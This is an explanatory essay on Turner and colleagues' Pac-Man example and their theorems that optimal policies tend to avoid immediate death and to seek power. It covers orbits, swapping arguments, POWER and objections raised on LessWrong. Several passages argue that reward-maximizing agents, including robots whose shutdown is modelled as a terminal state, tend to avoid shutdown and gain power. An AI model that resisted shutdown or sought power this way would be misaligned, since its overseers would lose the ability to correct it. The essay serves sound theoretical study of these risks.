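# Turner's Pac-Man example: why optimal policies tend to avoid immediate death

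## The Pac-Man example and what it claims

The Pac-Man example is a thought experiment from AI safety theory about an agent that plays Pac-Man, the 1980 arcade game in which the player moves through a maze, eating pellets and dodging ghosts. The agent has no survival instinct and gets no reward for staying alive, but for most of the goals it might have, the best play keeps it away from a nearby ghost. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use the example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to illustrate a theorem about instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as survival, serve a wide range of final goals.

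In the example, a ghost is close by on Pac-Man's left. If he goes left, the ghost kills him and the game-over screen appears. If he goes another way (call it right), the rest of the game is still open to him. The maze, the ghosts and the rules of movement are the same as in the arcade game, but the score is replaced by an arbitrary number for each possible screen. The question is which move is best as those numbers vary.

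### The game as a decision process

A state is everything the agent sees at one moment. In Pac-Man, a state is one game screen, showing the maze, the remaining pellets, and the positions of the player and the ghosts. On each turn the agent takes an action, and the rules of the game, including those that move the ghosts, produce the next screen, possibly with some element of chance. The next screen depends only on the current screen and the action, not on earlier screens. A model of states, actions and transitions with this property is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. Turner's theorems cover MDPs with a finite number of states.

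A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. In Pac-Man, it gives a move for every possible screen, including screens that a player following the policy will never reach.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, here a screen of the game, and the agent collects the number of every screen it passes through. Ordinary Pac-Man roughly works this way, since the score is a running total of rewards. But a reward function need not resemble the score. It might give 1 to every screen with Pac-Man in the top row and 0 to the others, or give each screen a random number.

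Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones, and the discount rate, written γ, sets by how much. It is a number from 0 to 1. At a discount rate of ½, reward one turn from now is worth half as much as reward now, and reward two turns from now a quarter. If a policy leads through the screens s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its value under the reward function R is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

or the expected value of that sum, where chance plays a part. An optimal policy is one that makes this value as large as possible from every state.

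A terminal state is one where every action leads straight back to the same state. In the MDP, the game-over screen is a terminal state, so a player who dies stays there forever and collects its reward at every step. The model doesn't fix the value of death at zero or build in a penalty for it, and if the game-over screen's reward is high enough, dying is optimal. Turner and colleagues also stipulate that the screen shows the final configuration of the game, so deaths in different places lead to different terminal states, each with its own reward.

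The better move can depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the game-over screen on the left pays 0.5 per step. On the right, Pac-Man must pass through 100 screens that pay nothing before reaching a different terminal state that pays 0.6 per step. Both terminal states pay forever, so the agent can compare 0.5 with 0.6 × γ¹⁰⁰, where γ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 0.99, the right-hand figure is about 0.22, and the agent should walk into the ghost. At 0.999, it is about 0.54, and the agent should turn around. The optimal move changes at a discount rate of roughly 0.998.

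An average-optimal policy maximizes reward per step over an unlimited future, so the 100 empty screens do not affect its choice, and neither would a million. Only the long-run pattern of play matters, such as staying on one terminal screen or going around a loop. Going left leaves the player one such pattern, whereas Turner and colleagues estimate that avoiding the ghost leaves thousands within reach. The theorem itself concerns Blackwell-optimal policies, which stay optimal for every discount rate close enough to 1 and are always average-optimal as well.

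### The exact claim

The example keeps Pac-Man's states, actions and transitions but discards the score, so the reward function can be any assignment of numbers to screens. At the screen with the ghost on the left, it is average-optimal to go right rather than left for most reward functions. "Most" means that, among all the ways to assign the same numbers to different screens, going right is strictly better in at least as many assignments as going left is. A reward function that gives every screen the same number makes every move optimal, so it counts for neither side.

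Turner and Tadepalli (2022) restate the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. For most reward functions, they write, at least one average-optimal policy avoids "immediate death" and heads to some future terminal state instead.

The claim covers only immediate death, and the terminal state an agent reaches later may also be a death. If an agent's highest reward is for a game-over screen in the bottom right corner with three pellets left, it will dodge the ghost on its left, eat nearly the whole maze, and then seek out a ghost in the bottom right corner. Its behavior in the pictured scene looks like self-preservation, but over the whole game it is closer to the opposite. The claim is that optimal players rarely have reason to die *here and now*, when doing so would fix the outcome at one screen out of a great many. It doesn't imply that they live long or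 avoid ghosts in general.

The agent also has nothing one could call a wish to live. The model consists of screens, numbers and a maximization, and it assigns no number to being alive as such. Survival matters only because a dead player can't reach any other screen. The same is true of the ordinary game, where losing a life subtracts no points. Death limits the score because the player can't eat any more pellets.

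The claim is about how common reward functions that make left optimal are, and it allows that some exist. One example gives 1 for the game-over screen reached by going left and 0 for everything else. The claim is more open to challenge on far-sightedness, because it needs an agent that gives the distant future nearly full weight. At a discount rate of 0, only the next screen counts. If each screen's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the game-over screen is then as likely as the screen on the right to have the higher reward, and the tendency to avoid the ghost disappears.

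The claim in the Pac-Man example comes from working out the best move for each reward function and counting how many reward functions make each move best. No agent learns anything along the way. The name "instrumental convergence" suggests a process in which agents start out different and gradually come to behave alike. Andrew Critch, one of Turner's co-authors, objected to the word "convergence" for this reason and asked what was supposed to be converging, since an optimal policy does not change.

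### The dispute over survival instincts

Why go to this trouble over an arcade game? The background is an argument about whether advanced AI systems would resist being switched off.

Steve Omohundro conjectured in 2008 that AI systems with quite different goals would share certain drives, including self-preservation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2014, arguing that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations," so we should expect many kinds of intelligent agent to pursue them. A machine that maximizes the number of paperclips and one that maximizes the number of blue pixels in a webcam feed will each achieve less of its goal if someone turns it off and more if it controls more computers, even though neither values its own existence. Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that turns the planet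 and everyone on it into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

Other researchers thought this was a human trait that people were projecting onto machines. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that AI "never needed to evolve, so it didn't develop the survival instinct" that, in their account, leads to the impulse to dominate others. Animals avoid death because natural selection removed the ones that didn't. Computer programs didn't go through that process, so on this view there is no reason to expect them to avoid death.

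In the Pac-Man example, Turner and colleagues accept LeCun and Zador's premise that the agent never evolved and has no instincts. The example shows that an agent without a survival instinct can still have a reason to survive, which comes from the structure of the game: one move leads to a single outcome and the other leads to thousands. Turner and colleagues attribute the tendency to optimal behavior combined with certain symmetries in the environment, and their derivation doesn't rely on anthropomorphism. They also mention work on Atari games in which avoiding death helps an agent complete the game and also helps an agent that is only optimizing for curiosity.

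This seems right as a reply to the argument from evolution, but the dispute calls for a broader one. LeCun and Zador were mainly worried about talk of domination, and Pac-Man does not dominate anyone by avoiding a ghost. Turner and colleagues say that optimal policies for Pac-Man do not seek power in the real world. They think their results suggest that optimal policies for real-world environments would seek power, but they concede that they have no formal account of when such policies disempower other agents.

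The Pac-Man example is a weaker answer to Zador's second argument. In the same 2019 debate, he said that killing all humans would be optimal in almost none of the scenarios one might consider, perhaps in a set of measure zero. Turner noticed that this has the same form as his own claim. Both claims concern the share of a set of objectives for which some action is optimal, but the sets differ. Zador had in mind the objectives people will actually give machines, in the situations those machines will actually face. The Pac-Man result covers every assignment of numbers to screens, nearly all of which no designer would write down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that a count over all reward functions leaves this out. They reply that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to specify even for someone who is trying.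 That is plausible, but the Pac-Man example can't establish it.

### How the example changed

The example has gone through several versions, and they do not all claim the same thing.

Turner published an informal account of the theory in 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, and rewrote it about a year later. The original claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power, which turned out to be false. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah, two other researchers in the field, pointed out that Turner had misread the result behind the claim. Turner later gave a small counterexample in which the agent chooses between a dead end and a path that leads to a further choice. For a suitable distribution of rewards and a low discount rate, the dead end is more likely to be optimal. From then on he claimed the tendency only for environments that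 meet certain conditions, as the case of a far-sighted Pac-Man next to a ghost does.

In the rewritten account, Turner used Pac-Man to explain states and transitions, then left the reader an exercise about the ghosts. The exercise is to decide whether one can conclude that avoiding them serves most goals, if the agent gives great weight to the future and the rewards are independent and identically distributed. The last condition means that each screen's reward is drawn separately from the same distribution, for instance as a random number between 0 and 1.

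The case he worked through just before the exercise illustrates the reasoning. An agent moves around a grid of eleven squares and can stop on any of them, but one is a trap it can never leave. A far-sighted agent should enter the trap only when the trap has the highest reward of all eleven squares. If the rewards are drawn independently, the chance of that is 1 in 11, and it shrinks with each additional square where the agent could stay. Pac-Man has thousands of possible endings, so a particular game-over screen will very seldom be the best of them.

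However, independently drawn rewards poorly represent any goal that a person would choose. Someone who wants Pac-Man to eat pellets will give similar rewards to similar screens. Turner admitted this at the time and defended the assumption as a starting point.

The final version of the paper, published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, no longer needs the assumption of independent draws. Turner and colleagues allow any probability distribution over reward functions, even one that puts all its weight on a single reward function, and compare each distribution with its own rearrangements across the screens. Pac-Man has moved from the exercises into the main text, where it illustrates how to apply the theory to a realistic game. The 2021 theorem is more general, but it does not give a figure like 1 in 11, which depends on independent draws. It guarantees only that at least as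 many rearrangements favor survival as go against it.

In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli reduced the game to three outcomes, with the ghost on the left and a cherry and an apple on the right. For simplicity, they treat these as the only terminal states. With so few outcomes, every rearrangement can be written out by hand. They now ask whether an agent has to be optimal to tend to avoid the ghost, or whether agents that choose in other ways, even at random, would also tend to avoid it. By this time Turner had come to doubt that a reward function is a good description of what a trained agent is after, as a footnote to the Pac-Man passage notes.

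## Why survival is optimal for most reward functions

### The three-outcome game

Turner and Tadepalli's three-outcome version of Pac-Man, with the ghost on the left and the cherry and apple on the right, is small enough to work through completely. An average-optimal agent compares only three numbers, which Turner and Tadepalli call utilities, and heads for the outcome with the largest.

Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them to the three outcomes:

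| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

Death is best in two rows and survival in four, because the reward of 10 can go in any of three places, and a player who dies on the next move can't reach two of them.

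These six reward functions form an orbit, which is the set of all reward functions that result from reassigning the same numbers to different states. There are infinitely many reward functions, so "more than half of them" has no meaning without a way to weight them. But each orbit is finite, and every reward function belongs to exactly one, so we can count the reward functions within each orbit.

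Repeated numbers make an orbit smaller. The numbers 10, 0 and 0 give only three reward functions. Death is optimal for one of them and survival for the other two. The numbers 10, 10 and 0 also give three. If both tens are assigned to fruit, survival is strictly better. If one is assigned to the ghost, death ties with a piece of fruit, so both moves are optimal. Three equal numbers give an orbit with only one reward function, for which both moves are optimal.

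For "most" reward functions to favor survival, at least as many must favor survival as favor death in every one of these orbits. The counts above, with survival first, are 4 to 2, 2 to 1, 1 to 0 and 0 to 0, so the three-outcome game meets this condition. The definition is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" in one respect, because an even split is enough. Without the apple, the game would have one death and one cherry, and every orbit would split evenly. Under this definition, most reward functions would then favor survival and most would also favor death.

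### The swapping argument

In any orbit, the reward functions that strictly favor death can't outnumber those that strictly favor survival. If a reward function strictly favors death, the ghost has the largest reward. Swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's gives the cherry the largest reward, so the new reward function strictly favors survival. A second swap restores the original, so different reward functions remain different after the first swap. Each reward function that strictly favors death therefore has its own partner in the same orbit that strictly favors survival.

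In the table, the swap turns (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5). The two rows in which the apple is best turn into each other. These are the extra rows in which survival is optimal, and they exist because going right can also lead to the apple, whose reward the swap doesn't change.

This argument does not require finding any optimal policies. That matters in the full game because finding one for even a single reward function would be a large computation, and there are uncountably many reward functions.

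### From three outcomes to the whole game

In the full game, Pac-Man might also circle an empty stretch of the maze forever, if the ghosts don't catch him. A long-run pattern, or recurrent state distribution, gives the share of time that a policy eventually spends in each state. A policy that stays on one game-over screen spends all its time there, and one that loops through four screens spends a quarter of its time on each. The loop's long-run reward per step is then the average of its four rewards.

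Turner and colleagues extend the swapping argument to this setting in Corollary 6.14 of the 2021 paper. The corollary concerns states in which the agent can stay forever if it chooses to, which they call 1-cycles. A terminal state is a 1-cycle that the agent can't leave. In its average-reward form, the corollary runs as follows:

- Suppose that the agent can reach two different 1-cycles, x and y, and can be certain of reaching whichever it picks. Then for most reward functions, it is average-optimal to end up in some long-run pattern other than staying in x.
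- If the agent can also reach a third 1-cycle, the reverse claim is false, which rules out the even split of the game without the apple.

The proof also works when loops are possible. If staying in x is strictly the best pattern, then x has a higher reward than y. Swapping their two rewards gives y the higher reward. Some loop may now be better than staying in y, but staying in x is no longer the best pattern, which is all the corollary requires.

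In the Pac-Man example, let x be the game-over screen that appears if the player goes left. By going right, he can reach many other game-over screens, each with its own final configuration. Each of these screens meets the corollary's condition if the player can reliably reach it, which he couldn't if the ghosts moved randomly. When the condition holds, most reward functions have some optimal way of playing that does not end on x.

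Average-optimal policies may pass through a state even if they tend not to end there. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the center of a room. The center is a 1-cycle, so average-optimal robots tend not to stay there forever, but they may cross it on the way to somewhere else. The game-over screen x has no exit, so any policy that enters x ends there, and a policy that ends elsewhere never enters x. Going left leads straight to x, so such a policy doesn't go left. The same reasoning applies to a robot whose designers model shutdown as a terminal state, and Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal robots tend to avoid shutdown.

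This conclusion holds for one screen at a time, and it doesn't imply that most reward functions favor surviving every screen. Suppose that the cherry in the three-outcome game is a second ghost, which Pac-Man meets after escaping the first, and that only the apple lies beyond it. The numbers in the table stay the same, so getting past the first ghost is optimal in four rows out of six. At the second ghost, going on to the apple is better than dying in three rows out of six, which still counts as "most." But avoiding both ghosts is optimal only if the apple is the best outcome, which happens in two rows out of six.

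### How large the majority is

The 2021 result implies that survival is optimal, or tied for optimal, in at least half of every orbit. This bound is low for a player with thousands of possible endings because the proof uses only one swap, even though the reward for being eaten by the ghost could be swapped with the reward for any other ending. Turner and colleagues left open whether a million suitable permutations would guarantee a larger share than one does.

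Turner and Tadepalli answered it the following year. Their theorem uses n permutations, meaning n ways to reassign the numbers, and it has three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every reward function that favors death into one that favors survival.
2. The new reward function is among those under consideration. If the count covers only positive rewards, for instance, a permutation may not produce a negative one.
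3. Two different permutations never produce the same reward function, even if they start from different ones.

Under these conditions, each reward function that favors death has n partners of its own that favor survival. Every orbit therefore contains at least n times as many members that favor survival as members that favor death, so survival is optimal or tied for at least n/(n + 1) of its members.

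The three-outcome game meets the conditions with n = 2. One permutation swaps the ghost's number with the cherry's, and the other swaps it with the apple's. Applying each swap to the two rows that favor death produces all four rows that favor survival. The third condition holds because the position of the largest number is enough to identify the swap. If the largest number is on the apple, the swap was between ghost and apple, and undoing it recovers the original row. The same argument works for any number of terminal states.

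Without the third condition, the guarantee fails. Turner and Tadepalli show this with an artificial decision rule that favors the ghost when the utilities of ghost, cherry and apple are (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and favors the fruit for the other three arrangements. Swapping the ghost's utility with either fruit's turns every case that favors the ghost into one that favors the fruit. But the two swaps produce each fruit case twice. For example, (3, 1, 2) comes from swapping ghost and cherry in (1, 3, 2) and from swapping ghost and apple in (2, 1, 3). The split is therefore 3 to 3, not 4 to 2.

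If an average-optimal Pac-Man can reach n terminal screens by going right, immediate death is strictly optimal for at most one in n + 1 of the reward functions in any orbit. With 999 such screens, that is one in 1,000. Turner and Tadepalli write that the figure for Pac-Man may be as low as one in a million, but they don't count the screens. They also work through a small environment where the agent has four places to stop, one of which is a dead end. There, the guaranteed minimum share of each orbit for which avoiding the dead end is optimal rises from one half, under the 2021 result, to three quarters.

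The probability can be calculated more exactly if the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of N terminal states has the same chance of getting the largest reward. If the agent must end up in one of these states, death on the left is best with probability exactly 1/N. The grid of eleven squares is a case of this kind, with a 1 in 11 chance, although the agent there can also stop on ordinary squares. If the player can also loop forever among other screens, a loop may sometimes give more reward than any terminal state, so the probability falls below 1/N.

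Both approaches give the same number, 1/N. If death on the left is one of N terminal states, there are N − 1 others, so by the n-to-1 theorem at most 1/N of reward functions strictly favor death. The theorem is more general because it holds in each orbit separately, while the calculation with independent draws gives only an average over random sets of numbers. For any set of numbers, however lopsided, immediate death is strictly best in at most 1/N of the rearrangements.

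### POWER

Turner and colleagues describe survival as power-seeking in comparison with dying. They take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it with a quantity called POWER, which is how well an agent can do from a state on average over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, the discounted total reward that the best policy for R collects from state s onward. E is the average over reward functions R drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it collects whatever it does. The discounted total usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the result to the size of a single reward.

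Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent on a game-over screen collects the same reward R forever, for a discounted total of R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of a game-over screen is 1/2.

Now suppose the agent is one step away from two terminal states. It will choose the better one, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3. With three terminal states, its POWER is 3/4. In general, the chance that n random numbers all fall below x is xⁿ, so the largest of them is n/(n + 1) on average.

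For a far-sighted Pac-Man in the three-outcome game, POWER is 3/4 before the first move. It falls to 2/3 if he goes right and to 1/2 if he goes left. Each additional outcome adds less POWER than the one before. Going from one outcome to two adds 1/6, and going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds about a millionth.

POWER values depend on the distribution. If the reward function is certain to give 1 to the game-over screen on the left and 0 to everything else, that screen has a POWER of 1. The state on the right has a POWER of 0, because the player can no longer reach that screen from there. Turner and colleagues therefore compare POWER as they compare optimality, by counting over the rearrangements of each distribution. A similar swapping argument shows that, for most distributions, the state on the right has at least as much POWER as the game-over screen at a discount rate of 1.

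A move can be optimal for most reward functions and still lead to less POWER, so the claim that optimal policies tend to seek POWER is not a tautology. Turner and colleagues give an example in an appendix. The agent has two possible moves, the rewards are uniform random numbers as before, and the discount rate approaches 1. One move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the move toward less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3.

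A map with three rooms produces the same numbers. From the entrance, the agent can go to room A or room B. It can stay in A forever or move on to B, and it can stay in B forever or move on to C, where it must remain. A has a POWER of 3/4 because the agent can end up in any of the three rooms from there, while B has a POWER of 2/3 because it leads to only two. If A has the highest reward of the three, which happens one time in three, the agent should go to A. Otherwise it should go straight to B, because passing through A would mean spending a step at a lower reward. Going straight to B is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though going to A keeps more options open.

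The detour adds only one step, so an average-optimal agent would be indifferent to it. The figures of one third and two thirds apply to policies that stay optimal as the discount rate approaches 1. For these policies, one extra step still decides between two routes to the same room.

Unlike the choice between A and B, Pac-Man's choice between left and right leads to separate sets of endings. Once Pac-Man dies, he can't reach the cherry or the apple. Turner and colleagues call this a fork in the road. If the patterns on one side of a fork include a copy of those on the other side, with only the states relabeled, the move toward the larger set tends to be average-optimal and to seek POWER.

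## Which versions of the game the argument covers

### How far ahead the agent looks

The benefits of survival come only later, so its advantage depends on the discount rate. On the forum, Turner illustrates this with a game in which the agent can eat candy or wait. If it eats the candy, it stays in that state forever. If it waits, it spends one turn in a waiting state, then chooses either a chocolate bar or a hug and stays in that state forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

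When the discount rate γ is 0, the agent compares only the candy with the waiting state, so waiting is optimal with probability 1/2. When γ is close to 1, the three final states matter most, and the probability is close to 2/3. In between, waiting is optimal if the candy's reward is below (1 − γ)W + γM, where W is the reward of the waiting state and M is the larger of the rewards for chocolate and the hug. Because the candy's reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability that waiting is optimal is the average of this expression, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. Waiting is more likely than not to be optimal at every discount rate above 0, but only slightly when the rate is close to 0.

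Other distributions can reverse this, as in Turner's counterexample with the dead end. In the version from an early draft of Turner and colleagues' paper, the longer route passes through two further states before a choice of two endings. Rewards are again independent, but high ones are more common, since the chance that a reward falls below x is x². At a discount rate of 0.12, the choice at the end makes up only 0.0144 of the weight in the longer route's value, and the two states along the way make up the rest.

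They report that the dead end is then optimal about 91% of the time, but that figure is a mistake. The chance is 1 minus the average of Y², where Y is the weighted average of rewards along the longer route. Y averages at least 2/3, so Y² averages at least 4/9, and the chance can't exceed 5/9. The correct figure is about 51%. The counterexample still holds, though narrowly, since the dead end is more likely to be optimal despite having less POWER. This happens because the median reward in this distribution is a little above the mean, so a single reward beats an average of several slightly more often than not. If the rewards were uniform, the longer route would be more likely to be optimal at every positive discount rate. For a short-sighted agent, then, which move is more often optimal depends on the reward distribution as well as the map of the game.

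Turner and colleagues have a result for all discount rates, Proposition 6.9, but it requires a stricter symmetry. The agent's options after one move must include an exact, turn-by-turn copy of its options after the other. In an example from the forum, a path with red gems leads to a small network of states, and a path with blue gems leads to a larger network that contains a copy of the small one. Taking the blue path is then optimal for most reward functions, however little the agent cares about the future.

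Pac-Man fails this test. If the player goes left, he sees the same game-over screen on the next turn and every turn after that. A copy of that on the right would have to be a screen that he can reach in one turn and keep forever. But as long as he is alive, the ghosts keep moving and the screen keeps changing, so the example works only for a far-sighted agent.

No discount rate below 1 is high enough to settle the optimal policy for every reward function, because the rate at which the optimal move changes can be arbitrarily close to 1. But Turner and colleagues show that, for any distribution over reward functions, the probability of drawing one whose optimal policy would still change at a higher discount rate shrinks to zero as the rate approaches 1.

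### Later deaths and victories

The claim concerns only the next move, and even a very far-sighted player may be heading for a later death. Ofer, a commenter who debated the theory with Turner at length on LessWrong, gave an example with five states in a row, the last of which represents shutdown. In each of the first four, the agent can stay forever or move on to the next. It can't go back, and Ofer compared it to a car on a one-way street. With independent rewards, a far-sighted agent in the first state should move on four times in five, because the best state is probably further along. The figure is three in four from the second state, two in three from the third, and one in two from the fourth. So from most of these states, most reward functions favor a step toward shutdown, and each step reduces the agent's POWER.

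Turner replied that the agent still tends not to end up in the last state, which has the highest reward only one time in five. Both are right, because an agent can be likely to take each of several steps toward shutdown and still be unlikely to take all of them. In Pac-Man the ghost is one move away, so asking whether the agent will move toward the ghost is the same as asking whether it will end up eaten. These questions have different answers when the ghost is ten moves away.

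The example also assumes that Pac-Man is on his last life. If he had another in reserve, he would lose a life by going left, but the game would continue. The next screen wouldn't be a terminal state, so Corollary 6.14, the result behind the claim about immediate death, wouldn't apply to entering it.

A reader on LessWrong asked Turner whether most reward functions favor finishing a level, or whether the agent would put it off because, like dying, it is irreversible. The agent might instead circle the maze to keep open the choice of which of the last two pellets to eat first. Turner answered that in the natural model, where later levels work differently from earlier ones, agents will tend to finish the level because most of the remaining possibilities are in later levels. He thought they would eat ghosts mainly to help them finish the level.

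This answer depends on there being another level. If the game stopped after one, the victory screen would be a terminal state like any other, and a far-sighted player with an arbitrary reward function would usually do better by not eating the last pellet. Turner's Tic-Tac-Toe example has no next level. A fixed opponent's replies are part of the rules, and the agent stays on the final board forever. In one position, five of the available moves end the game at once, while a sixth continues it and leaves five final boards within reach. For a far-sighted agent with independent rewards, the sixth move is optimal half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time, whether or not one of those five moves wins. Optimal policies tend to avoid any early ending, which looks like self-preservation in Pac-Man because the early ending there is death.

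### Why the later endings have to exist

The argument depends largely on the deaths that Pac-Man can reach by going right. If they didn't exist, and a player who got past the ghost could only go around in circles, the player would receive the average reward of the screens in a loop, and an average is less likely to be extremely high than a single reward is.

Neither of Turner's papers works out this case, but a small version is easy to calculate. Going left leads to one game-over screen, while going right leads to a choice of two loops, each with two screens and none shared. If all five rewards are uniform random numbers, the better loop's expected reward is 37/60 per step, so death is best with probability 23/60, or about 38%. If going right led to a choice of two terminal screens instead, death would be best one time in three.

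With more lopsided rewards, the majority can switch sides. Let the five rewards be −1, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000. There are 120 ways to assign them to the five screens:

| Reward for the game-over screen | Assignments | Death is best in |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24 | 24 |
| −10 | 24 | 24 |
| −100 | 24 | 16 |
| −1,000 | 24 | 0 |
| −10,000 | 24 | 0 |

For example, when death's reward is −10, death beats both loops, because even the loop with the −1 also contains −100 or worse. Death is best in 64 of the 120 assignments in the orbit, so most reward functions do not favor survival in this game. The swapping argument fails because exchanging the game-over screen's reward with that of one screen in a loop may leave the loop with a poor average.

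It therefore matters that each later death has its own game-over screen, with an undiluted reward that the proof can swap with the reward for dying now. If every death led to the same blank screen, an average-optimal player who could be sure of dying later would never do strictly better by dying immediately. The claim would still hold, but only because the player would lose nothing by going right.

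### Ghosts that move at random

Ofer's most serious objection concerns chance. Suppose that at least one ghost is always moving at random. If Pac-Man goes left, he lands on one particular game-over screen for certain. If he goes right, he can still die later, but he can't choose which game-over screen he lands on, because the screen shows where the random ghost is. No policy that goes right reaches any given final screen with probability 1, so the condition of Corollary 6.14 fails.

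According to Ofer, this objection doesn't apply to the arcade game because of a quirk in its design. The ghosts move by fixed rules except when they are blue, and blue ghosts can't kill Pac-Man, so the game is deterministic whenever he is in danger of immediate death. Ofer argued that few random environments have this property. If one action kills the agent with probability 0.7515746 and that exact probability appears nowhere among the consequences of the other action, no relabeling of states will turn one set of possibilities into part of the other.

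Turner and colleagues concede in the final paper that irregular randomness can make the theorem's symmetry condition hard to satisfy. Turner didn't consider this a large problem. He argued that an environment that almost has the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. For uniformly distributed rewards, he reasoned, a small change in where each policy leads should only slightly change the probability that an action is optimal. He sketched this argument quickly and didn't prove it.

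The sketch is plausible if the ghost seldom strays from its path, but less reassuring if it wanders. An average-optimal player values an even chance of two final screens the same as a loop that alternates between them, so the figures for loops also apply to these gambles. With two such gambles on the right, death on the left is best 38% of the time under uniform rewards, and it is again best for most reward functions in the orbit shown in the table.

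Adding options helps, but how much depends on how well the player can steer. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to survive, each leading to its own final screens, and the rewards are uniform:

- If each way leads to one certain screen, death is best about 0.1% of the time.
- If each leads at random to one of two screens, the figure is about 2%.
- If each leads at random to one of 100 screens, it is about 41%.

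In the last case the player has plenty of choices but little control, since averaging 100 rewards makes all the gambles look much alike.

Lopsided rewards make the problem worse. If there are still 1,000 gambles over 100 screens each, but every reward is a penalty and each penalty is 1,000 times the one before, a single terrible screen spoils a whole gamble. Dying at once is then best whenever every gamble contains a screen worse than the one on the left, which happens in about 93% of the assignments. Death is the cautious move here because it is the only certain outcome. So Ofer had found more than a gap in the proof, because the claim about most reward functions is false in a sufficiently random version of the game.

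Turner and Tadepalli (2022) partly extend the argument to games with chance. In the earlier three-outcome game, each choice led to a guaranteed outcome. In the paper's appendix, the agent instead chooses among lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. The n-to-1 result still holds if the lotteries on the right include n copies of those on the left, with the outcomes suitably relabeled. It applies to agents that maximize expected utility and to several other kinds of agent.

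The extension covers randomness that affects both sides alike. Suppose a second ghost is equally likely to be in either of two corners whenever Pac-Man dies, now or later. Each death then leads to one of two equally likely screens, and the later deaths can serve as copies of the immediate one. But in Ofer's version, the immediate death is certain and the later ones are not. A certain outcome can be relabeled only as another certain outcome, and there are none on the right, so the extension does not answer his objection.

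### What counts as a separate state

All these counts depend on which situations the model treats as different. The game-over screen on the left could instead be a thousand states that the player could choose among after dying. If the right still offered only a cherry and an apple, death would be best in 1,000 cases out of 1,002. Several people told Turner that his results therefore rested on subjective modeling decisions.

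Turner once thought so too, but he later rejected the idea. When engineers build an agent, they decide what it observes and which actions it can send. Those two encodings and the rules of the game determine the states and the transitions between them. An agent that sees Pac-Man screens has one state for each screen. Someone who claims that the red ghost's game-over screen is really "5 googolplex" states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) is making a claim about the agent's encoding that anyone can check and find false. Turner agreed that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to lead to immediate death.

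Extra states change the balance only if they multiply the endings that follow immediate death by a different factor than the other endings. If a version of the game let a dead player enter three initials, each death would lead to 17,576 final screens. That number would be the same for the immediate death on the left and for later deaths, so immediate death would keep the same share of the endings.

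Adam Shimi, another researcher, accepted Turner's conclusion but thought he had moved the subjectivity into the choice of how to encode the game. An engineer could give Pac-Man just three states: the starting position, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Going left and going right would then lead to one outcome each, so survival would have no numerical advantage. Shimi expected this to matter little in practice, because very coarse encodings make for bad players and very fine ones are unwieldy, so the usable ones probably resemble each other. Turner also found it plausible that the choice would seldom affect the conclusion, but he did not claim it. He insisted only that the encoding is a fact about the agent, which an outside observer can't change by imagining a different one.

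Ofer's example, in which an agent records every action in a blog that nobody reads, is harder to dismiss. Because the blog is part of the state, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. A Pac-Man version might always run for 1,000 turns and list every joystick move in a corner of the screen, including moves made after the player dies. With four possible moves per turn, 4⁹⁹⁹ final screens remain possible whether the player first goes left or right. Every orbit therefore splits evenly between the two choices, POWER is the same after either one, and the tendency to survive disappears.

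Turner accepted the mathematics. In such an environment, he said, most reward functions don't favor any particular kind of behavior, because a reward that can depend on the log can just as easily favor one sequence of moves as another. But he objected that the log is supernatural, since it keeps recording the agent's choices after the agent has been destroyed, which a security camera wouldn't do. Ofer answered that one could imagine a robot shut in a box, unable to affect anything outside, while a device still records the actions it selects.

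Turner is right about ordinary Pac-Man, because the arcade machine doesn't list the joystick moves of dead players. The log still exposes a weakness in counting reward functions. Adding it doesn't change the maze, the ghosts or the pellets, and a player who wants to eat pellets has the same reason as before to avoid the ghost. The count changes only because nearly all reward functions on the enlarged screen depend on the log. Ofer proposed weighting reward functions by how likely an AI system is to pursue them, which would favor simpler ones. Turner expected that some such weighting would restore the tendency to survive.

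## From Pac-Man to trained AI systems

Turner's theorem describes optimal play. Getting from there to a warning about real AI systems takes three further claims:

1. Training produces systems that act as if they were maximizing a reward function.
2. The share of reward functions that favor survival shows how likely a system is to have a goal that favors survival.
3. Systems that avoid shutdown will also take power from people.

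The theorem assumes the first claim and does not settle the other two. All three have met serious objections, several from Turner himself.

### What reward does to a network

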